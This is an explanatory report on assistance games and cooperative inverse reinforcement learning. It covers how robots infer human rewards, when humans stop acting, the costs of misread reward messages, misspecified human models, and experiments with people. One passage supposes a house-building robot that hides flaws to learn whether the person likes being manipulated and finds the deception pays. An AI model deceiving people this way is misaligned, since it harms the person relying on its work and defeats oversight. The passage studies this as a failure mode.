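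One cup is enough only because the reward is certain. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a harder version. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm in each round, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the human sees the payoff. The paper measures success by regret, the total shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm.

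Helping a human who knows the payoffs is easy. If she suggests the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull the arm she has suggested most often, and the expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. If nobody knows the payoffs at the start, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, even for a player who sees every reward.

The robot can help a human who is still learning if the arm she suggests most often is the one with the best average so far, which is a fairly weak condition. The robot keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls her most frequent suggestion. The average regret per round falls to zero because she sees enough of each arm to judge it.

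If the robot wrongly assumes that she already knows what she likes, it skips this exploration. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot which always pulls the arm she has suggested most often can then fail permanently. If she always suggests the arm that has looked best so far, early bad luck with the better arm can lead her and the robot to settle on the worse one. They then never try the better arm again, so she never finds out that she was wrong.

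They also show that a human who plays better alone doesn't necessarily do better with help. Suppose each arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the human follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. After a 1 she suggests the same arm again, and after a 0 she suggests a different one at random. Alone, she does badly because she abandons a good arm whenever it gives a 0, and so keeps pulling bad arms for a fixed share of the rounds. But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from her suggestion. It therefore has the same information as a player who saw the rewards, and the pair can match the best possible performance in an ordinary bandit.

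She could do the same by suggesting arm 1 after a reward of 1 and arm 0 after a reward of 0, whatever she thought of those arms. Her suggestions don't themselves reduce the reward, because the robot doesn't have to follow them. If she and the robot take turns pulling arms instead, she gives up reward whenever she pulls a worse arm to send a message, so using her choices only to communicate is less attractive.

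In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, a human who followed win-stay-lose-shift with the robot's help had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted policy. Across twelve simulated human policies, those whose early actions revealed more about the best arm tended to have lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82). A robot trained on the assumption that the human already knew the payoffs left four of the five kinds of simulated learner worse off than they were with no robot.

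A further result shows that, for the robot to choose the best of N arms with a probability of error no higher than f, her actions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about which arm is best. For 1,024 arms and a 10 per cent error rate, this is 8 bits. One typed character could carry that much, but only after she has learned that much from her own payoffs. With a free keyboard and noisy payoffs, one optimal arrangement is for her to type each round's payoff as it arrives and for the robot to decide what to try next.

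In a later retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan calls the permanent failure the paper's main result. He now finds the win-stay-lose-shift result, which the paper calls surprising, fairly obvious. He worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting and would have preferred an application to real human data. The simulated learners follow textbook rules, so the numbers don't show how much a real person would lose. But the permanent failure requires only a person who can't judge an option she hasn't properly tried and a robot that treats her early choices as settled.

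### When θ changes

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that θ could stand for two things. It might represent what a person would want overall, something like a welfare function in moral philosophy. Treating θ as fixed is then reasonable, but assuming that she knows it at the start is much less so. Or θ might represent how she feels from day to day, which she knows well enough but which changes. The keyboard result needs a θ that she knows and that doesn't change, and each reading meets only one of these conditions.

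Some changes in taste are compatible with a fixed θ. For example, a person may want coffee on weekdays and tea at weekends. If the state includes the day of the week, one θ covers both preferences, and she can type it once.

Changes that she can't foresee require more messages. Suppose her taste switches between tea and coffee with probability 0.1 each day, and she notices when it does. She should type only on the days when it switches, about one in ten, and the robot should take silence to mean that her preference hasn't changed. This averages 0.47 bits a day, less than half the one bit it would take to state her preference each morning if both drinks were equally likely.

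A code like this still assumes that both players can list every possible preference in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) drops this assumption too, because people talking to a language model often form and revise their goals during the conversation. It replaces θ with a set of natural-language goals whose number and content can change over time. The robot can ask questions, and the human's actions are her replies. Her opening message can't be complete in such a game, because some of the goals don't exist yet when she types it.

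| Assumption | What the players do if it fails | Does she still type once? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough distinguishable actions | She spells out θ over many steps, or uses one message for several values of θ | Only if a rough message will do |
| Little or no cost | She shortens the message until a further symbol would cost more than it adds | Yes, but less exactly, and not at all if the cost is too high |
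| The robot sees her actions | She repeats lost messages and keeps reporting facts that only she can see | Only if the message arrives and θ is all she has to report |
| A code fixed in advance | The robot learns from what people ordinarily do | No, she keeps acting and correcting |
| She knows θ from the start | The robot helps her try things, and she reports what she finds | Yes, but later, if one trial settles it; otherwise she types repeatedly |
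| θ never changes | She reports each change | Only if she can foresee the changes and type a rule for them |

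## Whether the human stops acting once the robot knows her goal

The human in Filan's example types in her reward function because messages are free, but that doesn't explain why she would then stop working. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe two players who both know θ as a "hive mind". The human stops only if the best joint plan for these two players leaves her nothing to do.

### What her work adds

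As before, W(s; θ) is the most that two players who both know θ can expect to earn from state s. It satisfies

W(s; θ) = max over aᴴ and aᴿ of ( R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ E[W(s′; θ)] )

Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. If the human sits out one step and the robot does its best without her, the pair loses

D(s; θ) = W(s; θ) − max over aᴿ of ( R(s, ∅, aᴿ; θ) + γ E[W(s′; θ)] )

D is never negative, because doing nothing is one of the human's options. In any state where D is positive, every optimal plan has her working. She can stop working permanently without loss only if D is zero in every state the robot would then reach alone.

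Suppose the human and the robot in the paperclip game work side by side every day, and that she may also rest, which the original game doesn't allow. With θ at 0.9, the best she can do in a day is make two paperclips, worth 1.8, while the robot makes 90, worth 81. If she rests, the total falls from 82.8 to 81. The loss is only 2 per cent, but she gains nothing by resting, so she goes on making paperclips after typing "0.9". She would do the same if the robot made 9,000 paperclips a day, because her two would still add 1.8.

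The answer changes if one player's work affects the value of the other's. If there is only enough wire for 90 paperclips a day, every paperclip she makes is one the robot can't make, so she adds nothing. The result is the same whether she stays or leaves, so Filan's phrase "at least one of the equilibria" describes this case exactly. But if the customer accepts a delivery only with her signature, her signing is worth everything the robot has made that day. In *AssistanceZero*, the aim of good design is an assistant whose actions complement the user's rather than merely predict or replace them.

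Even when both players know θ, they may have to decide who does what. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a correctly placed block earns 1 and a wrongly placed one loses 1. One of the two target shapes needs one more block at the side and one on top. The pair earns 2 if they fill different gaps and 0 if they both choose the same one. In their version, the robot sees the human's move first and takes the other gap. If the players moved simultaneously, a robot that knew the shape could still choose the same gap as the human. Unless they had divided the work beforehand, she would have a reason to type again, to tell the robot which gap she was about to fill.

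### What effort costs her

So far, the shared reward has not counted the effort of her work. Suppose each day she works subtracts c from it. With θ at 0.9, she works if c is below 1.8 and stops if it is above. In general, the threshold is the larger of 2θ and 2(1 − θ), so it is 1 for someone who values the two products equally and 2 for someone who wants only one of them. The reward in a CIRL game can depend on her actions as well as their results, so c can also be negative. For example, a person who enjoys bending wire may have reason to continue even when her paperclips add nothing to the reward.

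If the penalty for effort is high, the human may work just long enough to inform the robot. Suppose c is 3, there is no keyboard, and the two work together for ten days without discounting, choosing their actions simultaneously each day. If she rested every day whatever her preference, the robot would learn nothing and make 50 of each product daily, for a total reward of 500. If she makes two paperclips on the first day, she loses 1.2, but the robot sees them and makes 90 paperclips on each of the other nine days. This raises the total to 777.8, so she works for one day and stops.

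With a free keyboard, the human would type her preference on the first day and never make anything, for a total of 779. This outcome, which Filan described, depends on the effort cost as well as the keyboard. If c were 1, she would type her preference and then work all ten days.

### Models in which she has to leave

In some models, the human stops acting because the rules give her no more turns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an apprenticeship CIRL game as one with a learning phase, in which the players take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts independently. Their paperclip game is an example, with one turn in each phase. In their navigation experiment, the human steers for the first half of the time steps, and then the robot starts from a random position and steers alone.

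In these games the human has to leave after the learning phase, whatever the value of θ or the penalty on her effort, so her absence doesn't show what she would choose. This rule does change how she acts during the learning phase, because that is her only chance to teach the robot what she wants it to know.

Shah and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), relate reward learning to a two-phase form of assistance with communicative actions. In an active reward learning problem, the robot has an environment without a reward function, a prior over θ, a set of questions, a set of answers, and a decision function. The decision function gives the probability that a human with parameter θ will choose each answer to each question. The robot asks k questions, updates its belief about θ, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under that belief.

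An assistance problem is an assistance game in which the human's policy is fixed and known to the robot, so only the robot's policy remains to be found. In the two-phase communicative form, the robot first asks k questions while the environment stays the same, and the human's answers affect only the robot's belief. In the second phase, the robot acts and the human does nothing.

The two kinds of problem are equivalent, in the sense that each can be turned into the other and a best policy for one gives a best policy for the other. To turn reward learning into assistance, we add k steps at the start of the game, make the questions the robot's actions, and have the human answer according to the decision function. To go the other way, we treat the robot's actions in the first phase as the questions and the human's as the answers. In both problems, the same answers lead to the same belief, and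 the robot then faces the same choice of policy. The added steps multiply every later reward by γᵏ, which doesn't change which policy is best.

Typing in the reward function and leaving is the case where the robot asks one question (k = 1), "What is θ?", and the human answers truthfully. This in effect turns the assistance game into reward learning. The equivalence gives no reason to expect her to act this way, because it takes her policy as given.

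The human and the robot can take much longer to finish if she first communicates her goal and then leaves the robot to act alone. In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, two players who work together throughout finish either dish in two steps. If the human could name the dish, spent one step doing so while the robot waited, and then left, the robot would need three more steps for the sandwich or four for the soup, because it would have no help from her and no head start on the meat.

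With separate phases, the robot must also ask any questions before it knows which situations will arise. Suppose there are twenty possible situations, each with a 10 per cent chance of arising once. Answering a question takes the human time that she values at 1, and the answer adds 5 if the situation arises. A question asked in advance loses 0.5 on average, so the robot does best to ask nothing. If it can instead ask when a situation arises, it gains 4 each time, or 8 in total on average. The human must stay available for this, though she may have nothing to do for most of the game.

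### Two trained agents

Two studies show what players do when they learn their policies by trial and error and nobody tells them when to stop acting. In *Training an Interactive Helper*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks to play a collecting game in which they cannot send each other messages. The players move along a row of five cells. Over 100 steps, twenty objects of two kinds appear alternately at the two ends, and each disappears after nine steps if nobody collects it. Collecting an object of one kind earns a reward of 1, and collecting one of the other kind loses 1. Only one player knows which kind is good. That player also loses 0.1 for each step in which it moves, a penalty the researchers added to make any delegation easy to see.

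On its own, the informed agent took an average of 29.48 actions per game and earned 5.99 out of an expected maximum of 10. With the helper, it took 3.98 actions and the pair earned 9.29. If those actions are all moves, 2.55 of the 3.30 gain comes from the informed agent's lower movement penalties, and the other 0.75 comes from better collecting.

The informed agent acted early in the game and did little afterwards. If the first object was good, the agent collected it. If the object was bad, the agent stayed still, and the helper inferred that the other kind was good. Staying still carried no penalty, so in half the cases the agent could inform the helper with almost no loss of reward. Later in the game, it left even the good objects right next to itself for the helper to fetch from across the row. The agent learned this division of labour in stages during training, first collecting objects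 itself, then sharing the work, and finally leaving it to the helper.

The informed agent has reason to stop acting in this game, because the helper can do everything it can and only the informed agent is penalised for moving. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, ran a similar game with and without the penalty, so we can see how much the penalty matters. An informed agent and an assistant had ten steps to collect objects of one kind from a 5 × 5 grid that held ten objects of two kinds. For comparison, they also trained an informed agent alone and a pair in which the assistant could see from the start which kind to collect.

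| Charge per move by the informed agent | Informed agent alone | Assistant has to infer the kind | Assistant knows the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.6 (informed agent 3.3, assistant 1.3) | 4.9 (informed agent 2.5, assistant 2.4) |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 (informed agent 0.4, assistant 3.2) | 4.0 (informed agent 0.0, assistant 4.0) |

The last column is closest to the keyboard case because the assistant knows θ before anyone moves. Without the charge, the informed agent still earned about half of the reward, since two players can collect more in ten steps than one. With the charge, it left all the collecting to the assistant. The informed agent therefore stopped because it was charged for moving, not merely because the assistant knew θ.

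An assistant that has to infer θ must also remember it once the informed agent stops giving signs. When the researchers replaced the assistant's network with one that had no memory, the pair's reward under the charge fell from 3.6 to 2.0.

In another version, the assistant already knew what to collect in half of the games, and the informed agent couldn't tell which games these were. Moving also carried a small penalty, so volunteering the information would often have been wasteful. The informed agent learned to wait. When the assistant needed the information, it asked by moving into the informed agent's field of view, and the informed agent then stepped towards the object only if it was worth collecting. This order is the reverse of the keyboard case, in which the human would type in the reward function first and then stop acting.

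These results support the prediction about good policy pairs. The agents delegated when the reward favoured it, although they were never told to. But each pair had trained together for thousands of updates, on a reward that counted only objects and movement, and had developed its own signals. A person who meets a robot for the first time has no such history with it, and may have reasons for acting that the reward function leaves out.

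Woodward and colleagues tested their assistants with people, in a version where the players saw images of the grid and moving carried no penalty. Ten participants who didn't know the research each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. Their average score was 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the assistant, and they collected 2.9 of the 4.2 themselves. They kept working, as the planning argument predicts when work carries no penalty and time is short. This supports the argument only weakly, because people may well keep playing a game that an experimenter has set them without asking whether their moves add anything. No participant played with a penalty for moving, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would stop when the trained agents did.

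### Information that reaches her later

A human who keeps learning things about the world that the robot can't observe has a reason to stay involved, even if the robot knows her reward function perfectly and does all the physical work.

Suppose a customer phones the paperclip workshop every morning. On nine days out of ten, on average, he needs paperclips, so a paperclip is worth 0.9 and a staple 0.1. On the other days he needs staples, and the values are reversed. The human's goal is always to sell him what he needs. On the first day, she types in how the values depend on his order. The robot can't hear the phone, so if she then leaves, it does best to make 90 paperclips every day. These are worth 81 on the days he needs paperclips and 9 on the others, or 73.8 on average. If she stays and types in each day's order before the robot starts, its output is worth 81 every day.

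Her information is therefore worth 7.2 a day, four times as much as the two paperclips she could make. If making them subtracts 3 from the reward and answering the phone subtracts 1, she should stop making paperclips and keep answering the phone. She only needs to type on days when he wants staples, but she has to answer the phone every day to know which days those are. Connecting the robot to the phone line would remove the need for her to stay, but a more detailed statement of θ would not.

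Emmons and colleagues study a general form of this situation, called partially observable assistance games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also consider a human who repeatedly observes a state of the world that the assistant can't see. When the state can change from round to round, the assistant may learn little from what she did in the first round about what to do in the tenth.

She may also still be learning her own tastes, as in the bandit problem of Chan and colleagues, so she can't finish informing the robot about them until she has learned them herself.

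The human might also stay to check that the robot has understood her. In the row-of-cells game, the informed agent sometimes signalled again after the helper had played badly. Woodward and colleagues took this as a sign that the informed agent was monitoring the helper's performance. A human who has typed θ could do the same, as long as the robot still treats her actions as evidence about her goal.

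## What a misread message costs

A human who types in θ and leaves relies on the robot to read the message as she meant it. Hadfield-Menell called this brittle because nothing limits the loss if she encodes her preferences by one rule and the robot decodes them by another. He told Filan that in many codes a small change is enough to make the robot minimise her reward.

The paperclip game has a code of this kind. Suppose the human types "0.9", meaning that a paperclip is worth 0.9 to her and a staple 0.1. If the robot reads the number as the value of a staple, it makes 90 staples, the worst of its three options. They are worth 9 to her, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. She stated her preference correctly, but the robot used a rule that differs from the correct one by one word in its manual.

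Hadfield-Menell compared typing in the reward function with doing a task while the robot imitates the person. Imitation conveys less about her goals, but it relies only on people being able to do roughly what they want. People make mistakes, but the size of those mistakes can be related to how much is at stake, which in theory limits the damage.

Suppose the human has no keyboard and can make only two paperclips or two staples, and the robot makes 90 of whatever she makes. If she never errs, the robot's items are worth 67.50 on average. If she chooses by the usual exponential rule with β = 5, she makes the wrong product 7 per cent of the time, mostly when she hardly cares which she gets, and the average falls only to 66.76. If she erred just as often but regardless of θ, it would fall to 64.38, a loss about four times as large. A robot that has swapped the labels errs in this second way,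 because it misreads her strong preferences as readily as her weak ones.

### Too many good codes

With n reward parameters and n messages, there are n! equally good codes, and the game's rules don't specify which one to use. If the human and the robot each picked a code at random for ten parameters, their codes would match completely once in 3,628,800 attempts on average. The robot would read an average of one parameter in ten correctly, which is no better than guessing.

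Hadfield-Menell said that the human has turned a preference specification problem into a "preference specification specification problem". She now has to specify how the robot should read her specification, and any explanation she gives is another message for it to decode. He wasn't sure that this reduced the risk much.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not solve the coordination problem of how the human and the robot might come to share a code, which they leave to future work. They acknowledge that programming both players in advance is "clearly infeasible in reality".

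Three words, "paperclips", "staples" and "both", are enough for the paperclip game, but even these can be matched to batches in six ways. The table gives the average value of the robot's items for each matching, excluding the two items the human makes. The figures were calculated for this report from the payoffs in the 2016 paper, which does not include them, with θ uniform between 0 and 1 as before.

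| How the robot reads the three words | Number of codes | Robot's items |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 67.78 |
| Confuses "both" with one of the products | 2 | 58.33 |
| Gets all three wrong | 2 | 36.11 |
| Swaps "paperclips" and "staples" | 1 | 23.33 |
| Ignores the message | – | 50.00 |

A robot that picked one of the six codes at random would average 46.67, so it would do better to ignore her.

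Suppose now that the only possible error is the swap, and that it happens with probability p. A robot that trusts the message then earns 67.78 − 44.44p on average. This is more than the 50 it would earn without a message as long as p is below 40 per cent, so even a quite unreliable message is better than none. But a correctly read demonstration by expert earns 67.50 without a keyboard. The extra precision of a typed message adds only 0.28 in this game, so typing is worse than demonstrating once p exceeds about 0.6 per cent, or one chance in 160.

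The loss is limited here because neither product can have negative value. Suppose instead that the robot can make up to N units of a single product, and that the value of each unit to the human is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. If she types the value and the robot reads it correctly, it makes N units when the value is positive and none when it is negative, earning N/4 on average. If it misreads the sign, it makes N units exactly when she doesn't want them and averages −N/4. With no message it averages 0. The worst possible outcome is −N, so it gets worse in proportion to how much the robot can make, and nothing in the code prevents the robot from reaching it.

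### A robot that allows for misreading

A robot needn't take the message at face value. If it knows how often misreadings happen, it can include them in its belief update, and it then never expects to do worse than by ignoring the message. For messages m and robot actions a,

Σ P(m) max over a of E[R(a) | m] ≥ max over a of E[R(a)]

where the sum is over all messages. The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without reading. The left-hand side can't be lower, because the robot could always choose that same action whatever the message was.

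In the paperclip game, a robot that sees the word "paperclips" and allows for a swap with probability p has a mean estimate of θ of 7/9 − 5p/9. It makes paperclips only if this is above 5/9, so p must be below 0.4. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, it makes the mixed batch whatever she types and earns 50. If p is above 0.6, it does the opposite of what she typed, and if p is 1, it does as well as it would with a correct code.

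But the inequality holds for the probabilities in the robot's own model, which may be wrong. If the robot puts the chance of a swap at 1 per cent, it follows the message and expects to earn 67.33. If the true chance is 70 per cent, it earns 36.67 on average. A badly wrong error model can do as much harm as having none, but a slightly wrong one does little, because in this game the robot's expected reward can fall below 50 by at most 44.44 times the error in its estimate of p.

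The robot also can't estimate p from the messages alone. People type "paperclips" and "staples" equally often under either code, so the robot could read thousands of people's messages without learning which code they use. But if it also sees the human make two staples after typing "paperclips", it knows that either she or it has the labels the wrong way round. If she only types, the robot loses this check on her messages.

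### When the robot is wrong about the person

An engineer could anticipate a swap. An early criticism of CIRL concerned people who depart from the equilibrium strategy in ways that are harder to handle. If the human is only noisy or slightly biased, the robot's belief still moves towards the right reward function. Other departures can make the robot confident in a wrong reward function, because it interprets her actions as though she were playing optimally. This can happen even if it can predict exactly what she will do.

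Suppose a person has circular preferences. When offered two drinks, she picks coffee over tea, tea over cocoa, and cocoa over coffee. When offered all three, she takes coffee one time in six, tea one time in three and cocoa half the time. The robot thinks that coffee is worth 0 to her and that either tea is worth 10 and cocoa 5, or the reverse. Offering all three carries a penalty of 1, so the robot offers only tea and cocoa. She takes tea, and the robot concludes that tea is her favourite. If it had offered all three, cocoa would have been her most likely choice, which would have suggested that cocoa was her favourite. Neither of the reward functions the robot considered describes her, so it should have stayed uncertain.

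In the next case, a person wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't without a hint. The robot assumes she is an optimal player, who would find the solution unaided. When she gives up, the robot infers that she didn't want to solve it, and if hints carry any penalty, it never gives her one.

The most worrying case is deception. A robot building a house can build honestly, in which case the human approves the house 80 per cent of the time, or hide the flaws, in which case she always approves. An approved honest house is worth 10 to her, and any rejected house is worth 0. The robot is unsure whether an approved house with hidden flaws is worth −100 to her, or 11 because she enjoys being manipulated.

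If she played optimally, she would reject the deceptive house whenever it was worth −100. Given equal odds, the robot would expect 5.5 from hiding the flaws once, compared with 8 from building honestly. But it would learn from her verdict which kind of person she was, and if she liked being manipulated, every later house would be worth 11 instead of 8. With at least three houses to build in total, trying the deception on the first has a higher expected value than never trying it. A real person can't see the hidden flaws, so she approves the house, and the robot becomes certain that she enjoys being manipulated.

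Allowing for random slips or swapped labels doesn't help in these cases, because the robot has given the true explanation zero probability and no evidence can raise it. Malik and colleagues partly answer the criticism by solving CIRL games in which the human doesn't have to act optimally. Their method requires only that her choices depend on the total reward each action leads to, and that someone knows how. This covers a noisy person, but it doesn't obviously cover the one with circular preferences, since no values for the three drinks would make her take the higher-valued one from every pair.

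*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how quickly the inferred reward deteriorates as the model of the person gets worse. The robot in the study picks the reward parameters under which a person's demonstrations are most likely. The gap between real and assumed behaviour is measured by KL divergence, which is zero if the two are the same and grows as the person does more of the things to which the model assigns low probability.

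Hong and colleagues first show that demonstrations can mislead a robot even when its model of the person is almost exactly right. If actions are continuous, then for any demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. They constructed this person by changing the probabilities of only the actions in the data, and they think real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

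Their second result gives a bound:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The bound on reward error requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in θ, where c measures how strongly it curves. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. But small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with either simulated biases or demonstrations by real people.

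This supports Hadfield-Menell's view of demonstrations, under a condition that typed codes usually don't meet. For example, if the human types θ to two decimal places, the probability that her message ends in 9 rises and falls ten times as θ goes from 0 to 1. A swap is also a large error by this measure, because it changes almost everything she types even though it changes the rule only slightly.

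Demonstrations can also mislead a robot. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are mistaken about what a person could have chosen. For example, if a shopper picks salted peanuts because the supermarket has no others left, a robot that thinks unsalted ones were available will conclude that she likes salt. In the paper's most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by her true reward function, of the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite reward function.

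In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), whether the robot had the right model of a person's irrationality mattered much more than which irrationality she had. One simulated person looks at most four steps ahead, so she heads for a nearby reward because she can't see one further away. A robot that assumes her only mistakes are random concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger than the one she chose.

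### Reading a lesson into ordinary behaviour

A robot can also find a message where the human sent none. The maze robot from the interview decodes each square a person visits as a reward value. If it watched someone who was just trying to get out of the maze, it would infer a reward function unrelated to what she wanted.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is safer for a robot to wrongly assume that a human is teaching it or to wrongly assume that she isn't. A literal robot assumes that the human acts only to do the task, while a pragmatic robot assumes that she chooses her actions to teach a literal robot. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared payoff, a pragmatic robot watching a human who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot watching one who is.

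The proof takes three steps. If the human is teaching, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because its policy is the best response to teaching. With a literal robot, teaching does at least as well as not teaching, because, by assumption, she teaches only in ways that don't make things worse. And if she isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because its model of her is right.

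The block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how large the difference can be. The game starts with two stacked blocks, and the human and then the robot each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A human who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to start at the side or on top.

Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.1. If it sees a block at the side, a literal robot raises this only to 0.18 and finishes shape B. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone teaching it to build B would have started on top, since that is never right for A. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A. The averages count 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one, as before:

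| The human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for the task alone | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Teaches | 1.8 | 2.0 |

So the pragmatic robot gains 0.2 if she is teaching and loses 0.7 if she isn't.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control over the result than a literal one, because it responds more to what she does, however accurate its model of her is. In their game, if the prior probability of A is below 1/3, a human who wants A can't get it from a literal robot whatever she does, but she always gets it from a pragmatic one. At a prior of 0.1, though, only one person in ten wants A, and the other nine do worse with the pragmatic robot if they haven't thought about teaching it.

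Their game also shows how two players might settle on a code without discussing it. Ordinary behaviour already makes a block on top a better sign of B than of A, and both players can work out the rest of the code from that. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the result to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people converge on because it stands out, such as meeting at noon.

A keyboard with unlabelled keys offers no such starting point. A human who ignores the robot has no reason to prefer one key to another, so a literal robot learns nothing from her typing. A human who wants to teach that robot then has no reason to prefer one key either. Their procedure would therefore start and end with babbling. Plain English avoids this problem, though the "0.9" example shows that players who share a language may still have to settle what a message means.

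Milli and Dragan warn against replacing the problem of specifying an objective with the equally hard problem of specifying the human. They also note that predicting people's actions more accurately doesn't necessarily help the robot make better inferences. The two codes for paperclips and staples are an extreme example because they predict the same messages equally well but give them opposite meanings.

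### Learning a code from rewards

In a CIRL game the robot never sees its reward, so it could go on using a swapped code indefinitely. If it did see the reward in the paperclip game, it could detect the mistake after one batch, unless the human had asked for both products. A correctly read message always leads to a batch worth at least 50, and a swapped one to a batch worth less than 40.

In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published in July 2026, the assistant has this information. They measure success by regret, defined here as the amount by which the players' total reward over T rounds falls short of 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed policy pair would have earned.

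In the first method, the players have no agreed code. The human uses past preferences to work out what a planner controlling both players would do, then plays her half of that plan. The assistant runs a separate learning process for each of her actions, using the rewards to learn how to respond. She rarely changes her plan, but whenever she does, the assistant has to learn again. Over T rounds, total regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

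In the second method, the players share a map from sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant. They also share a random string of actions, which she uses to announce an instruction. When her plan changes, she plays the string and then the sequence for the assistant's new policy, which the assistant adopts without trial and error. If each player has ten actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the string takes 12 rounds and the sequence another 10. The probability that she ever plays the string by accident is at most one in a million. Regret now grows only as √T, again apart from logarithmic factors.

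If we ignore those factors and the constants, the average shortfall falls to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds with the shared map and after 100 million without it. By this rough measure, the shared map saves many rounds, but both methods reach the same standard in the long run. This compares two guarantees, so it doesn't prove that the map is necessary. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players could achieve the √T rate without it.

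They also show that no method can improve on √T in every game. Their example gives the human only one action, so she can't send any information, even with a code. With a keyboard, she and the assistant can play perfectly from the first round if she has a free message for every preference and the assistant knows both the code and the reward function.

The 63 per cent limit, which applies with or without the shared map, comes from the difficulty of deciding what to say with too few messages. Suppose the human has two buttons and six possible moods, and the robot can cook three dishes. The first dish suits moods 1 to 4, the second suits 1, 2 and 5, and the third suits 3, 4 and 6. If she assigns a button to the first dish because it suits the most moods, her two buttons can cover only five moods, but assigning them to the second and third dishes covers all six. With many dishes and moods, no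 known efficient method always finds the best few dishes, and the proof of the limit relies on this problem. If she had a button for every dish, she wouldn't need to choose among them, and the players would only have to agree on which button meant which dish.

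## Experiments on telling and showing

Filan's scenario, in which a human types in her reward function and leaves, assumes that people describe their rewards to a machine that is about to act alone. Hadfield-Menell's objection assumes that demonstrations are more robust to misunderstanding than statements. Both assumptions are about people, and researchers at Princeton have partly tested them.

### Guides, tourists and mushrooms

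In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how people advise someone who will later act without them. In their game, a guide advises a tourist who picks one mushroom from each patch he visits. There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, red adds nothing and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1, a solid cap adds nothing and stripes subtract 1. The reward parameter θ is the list of these six numbers, which the guide knows and the tourist doesn't.

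The guide sees the tourist's first patch, which holds three kinds of mushroom, and may say one thing, either an instruction or a description. An instruction names a mushroom to take. If a patch doesn't contain it, the tourist picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2", which the tourist can use in every patch.

The number of patches the tourist will visit is called the horizon, H. It measures how long he acts unsupervised, since the guide sees only the first patch. The value of an utterance per patch is

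U = (1/H) × present + (1 − 1/H) × future

where "present" is the reward the tourist can expect in the first patch and "future" is his average over all 84 possible patches.

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom, worth 1, and two blue ones, worth −2 and −3. The tourist follows descriptions with a little random error, and the formulas of Sumers and colleagues then give these rewards:

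| The guide says | First patch | Each later patch |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 |

Of these three, the instruction is best if the tourist visits only one patch. If he visits two to eight, the guide should warn him about blue mushrooms. If he visits nine or more, she should tell him about green ones, even though his first patch has none and he will have to pick at random there.

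As the horizon grew, the researchers' simulated guide changed her advice in the same order. They then ran the simulation from all 84 first patches with horizons from 1 to 10, comparing a guide who could only instruct with one who could only describe. With one patch to visit, the instructing guide always got the tourist the best mushroom, for an average of 1.75. At longer horizons, the describing guide did better. Instructions did somewhat better relative to descriptions when patches held five mushrooms instead of three, because naming one feature then identifies the best mushroom less often.

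Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from menus, which produced 2,772 utterances. The tourists had one, two or four patches to visit. Participants never learned how their tourists fared, so they had to judge for themselves what would help.

Participants favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when he had more. Their choices changed a great deal between one patch and two, and much less between two and four (p = 0.04). Three gave only instructions, three only descriptions, and the other 93 used both.

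Participants were also more truthful than the model predicted, and almost always gave the true value. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward will sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, because the tourist then follows the advice more reliably.

So people move from orders towards statements about rewards as the listener becomes more independent. But a single description gives much less information than a typed reward function, and no participant had the option of sending the values of all six features. If each feature can have any of five values, there are 15,625 possible reward functions, and one description leaves 3,125 of them. A tourist who has heard only that green is worth 2 earns about 1.28 a patch, while one who knew all six values could earn 1.75.

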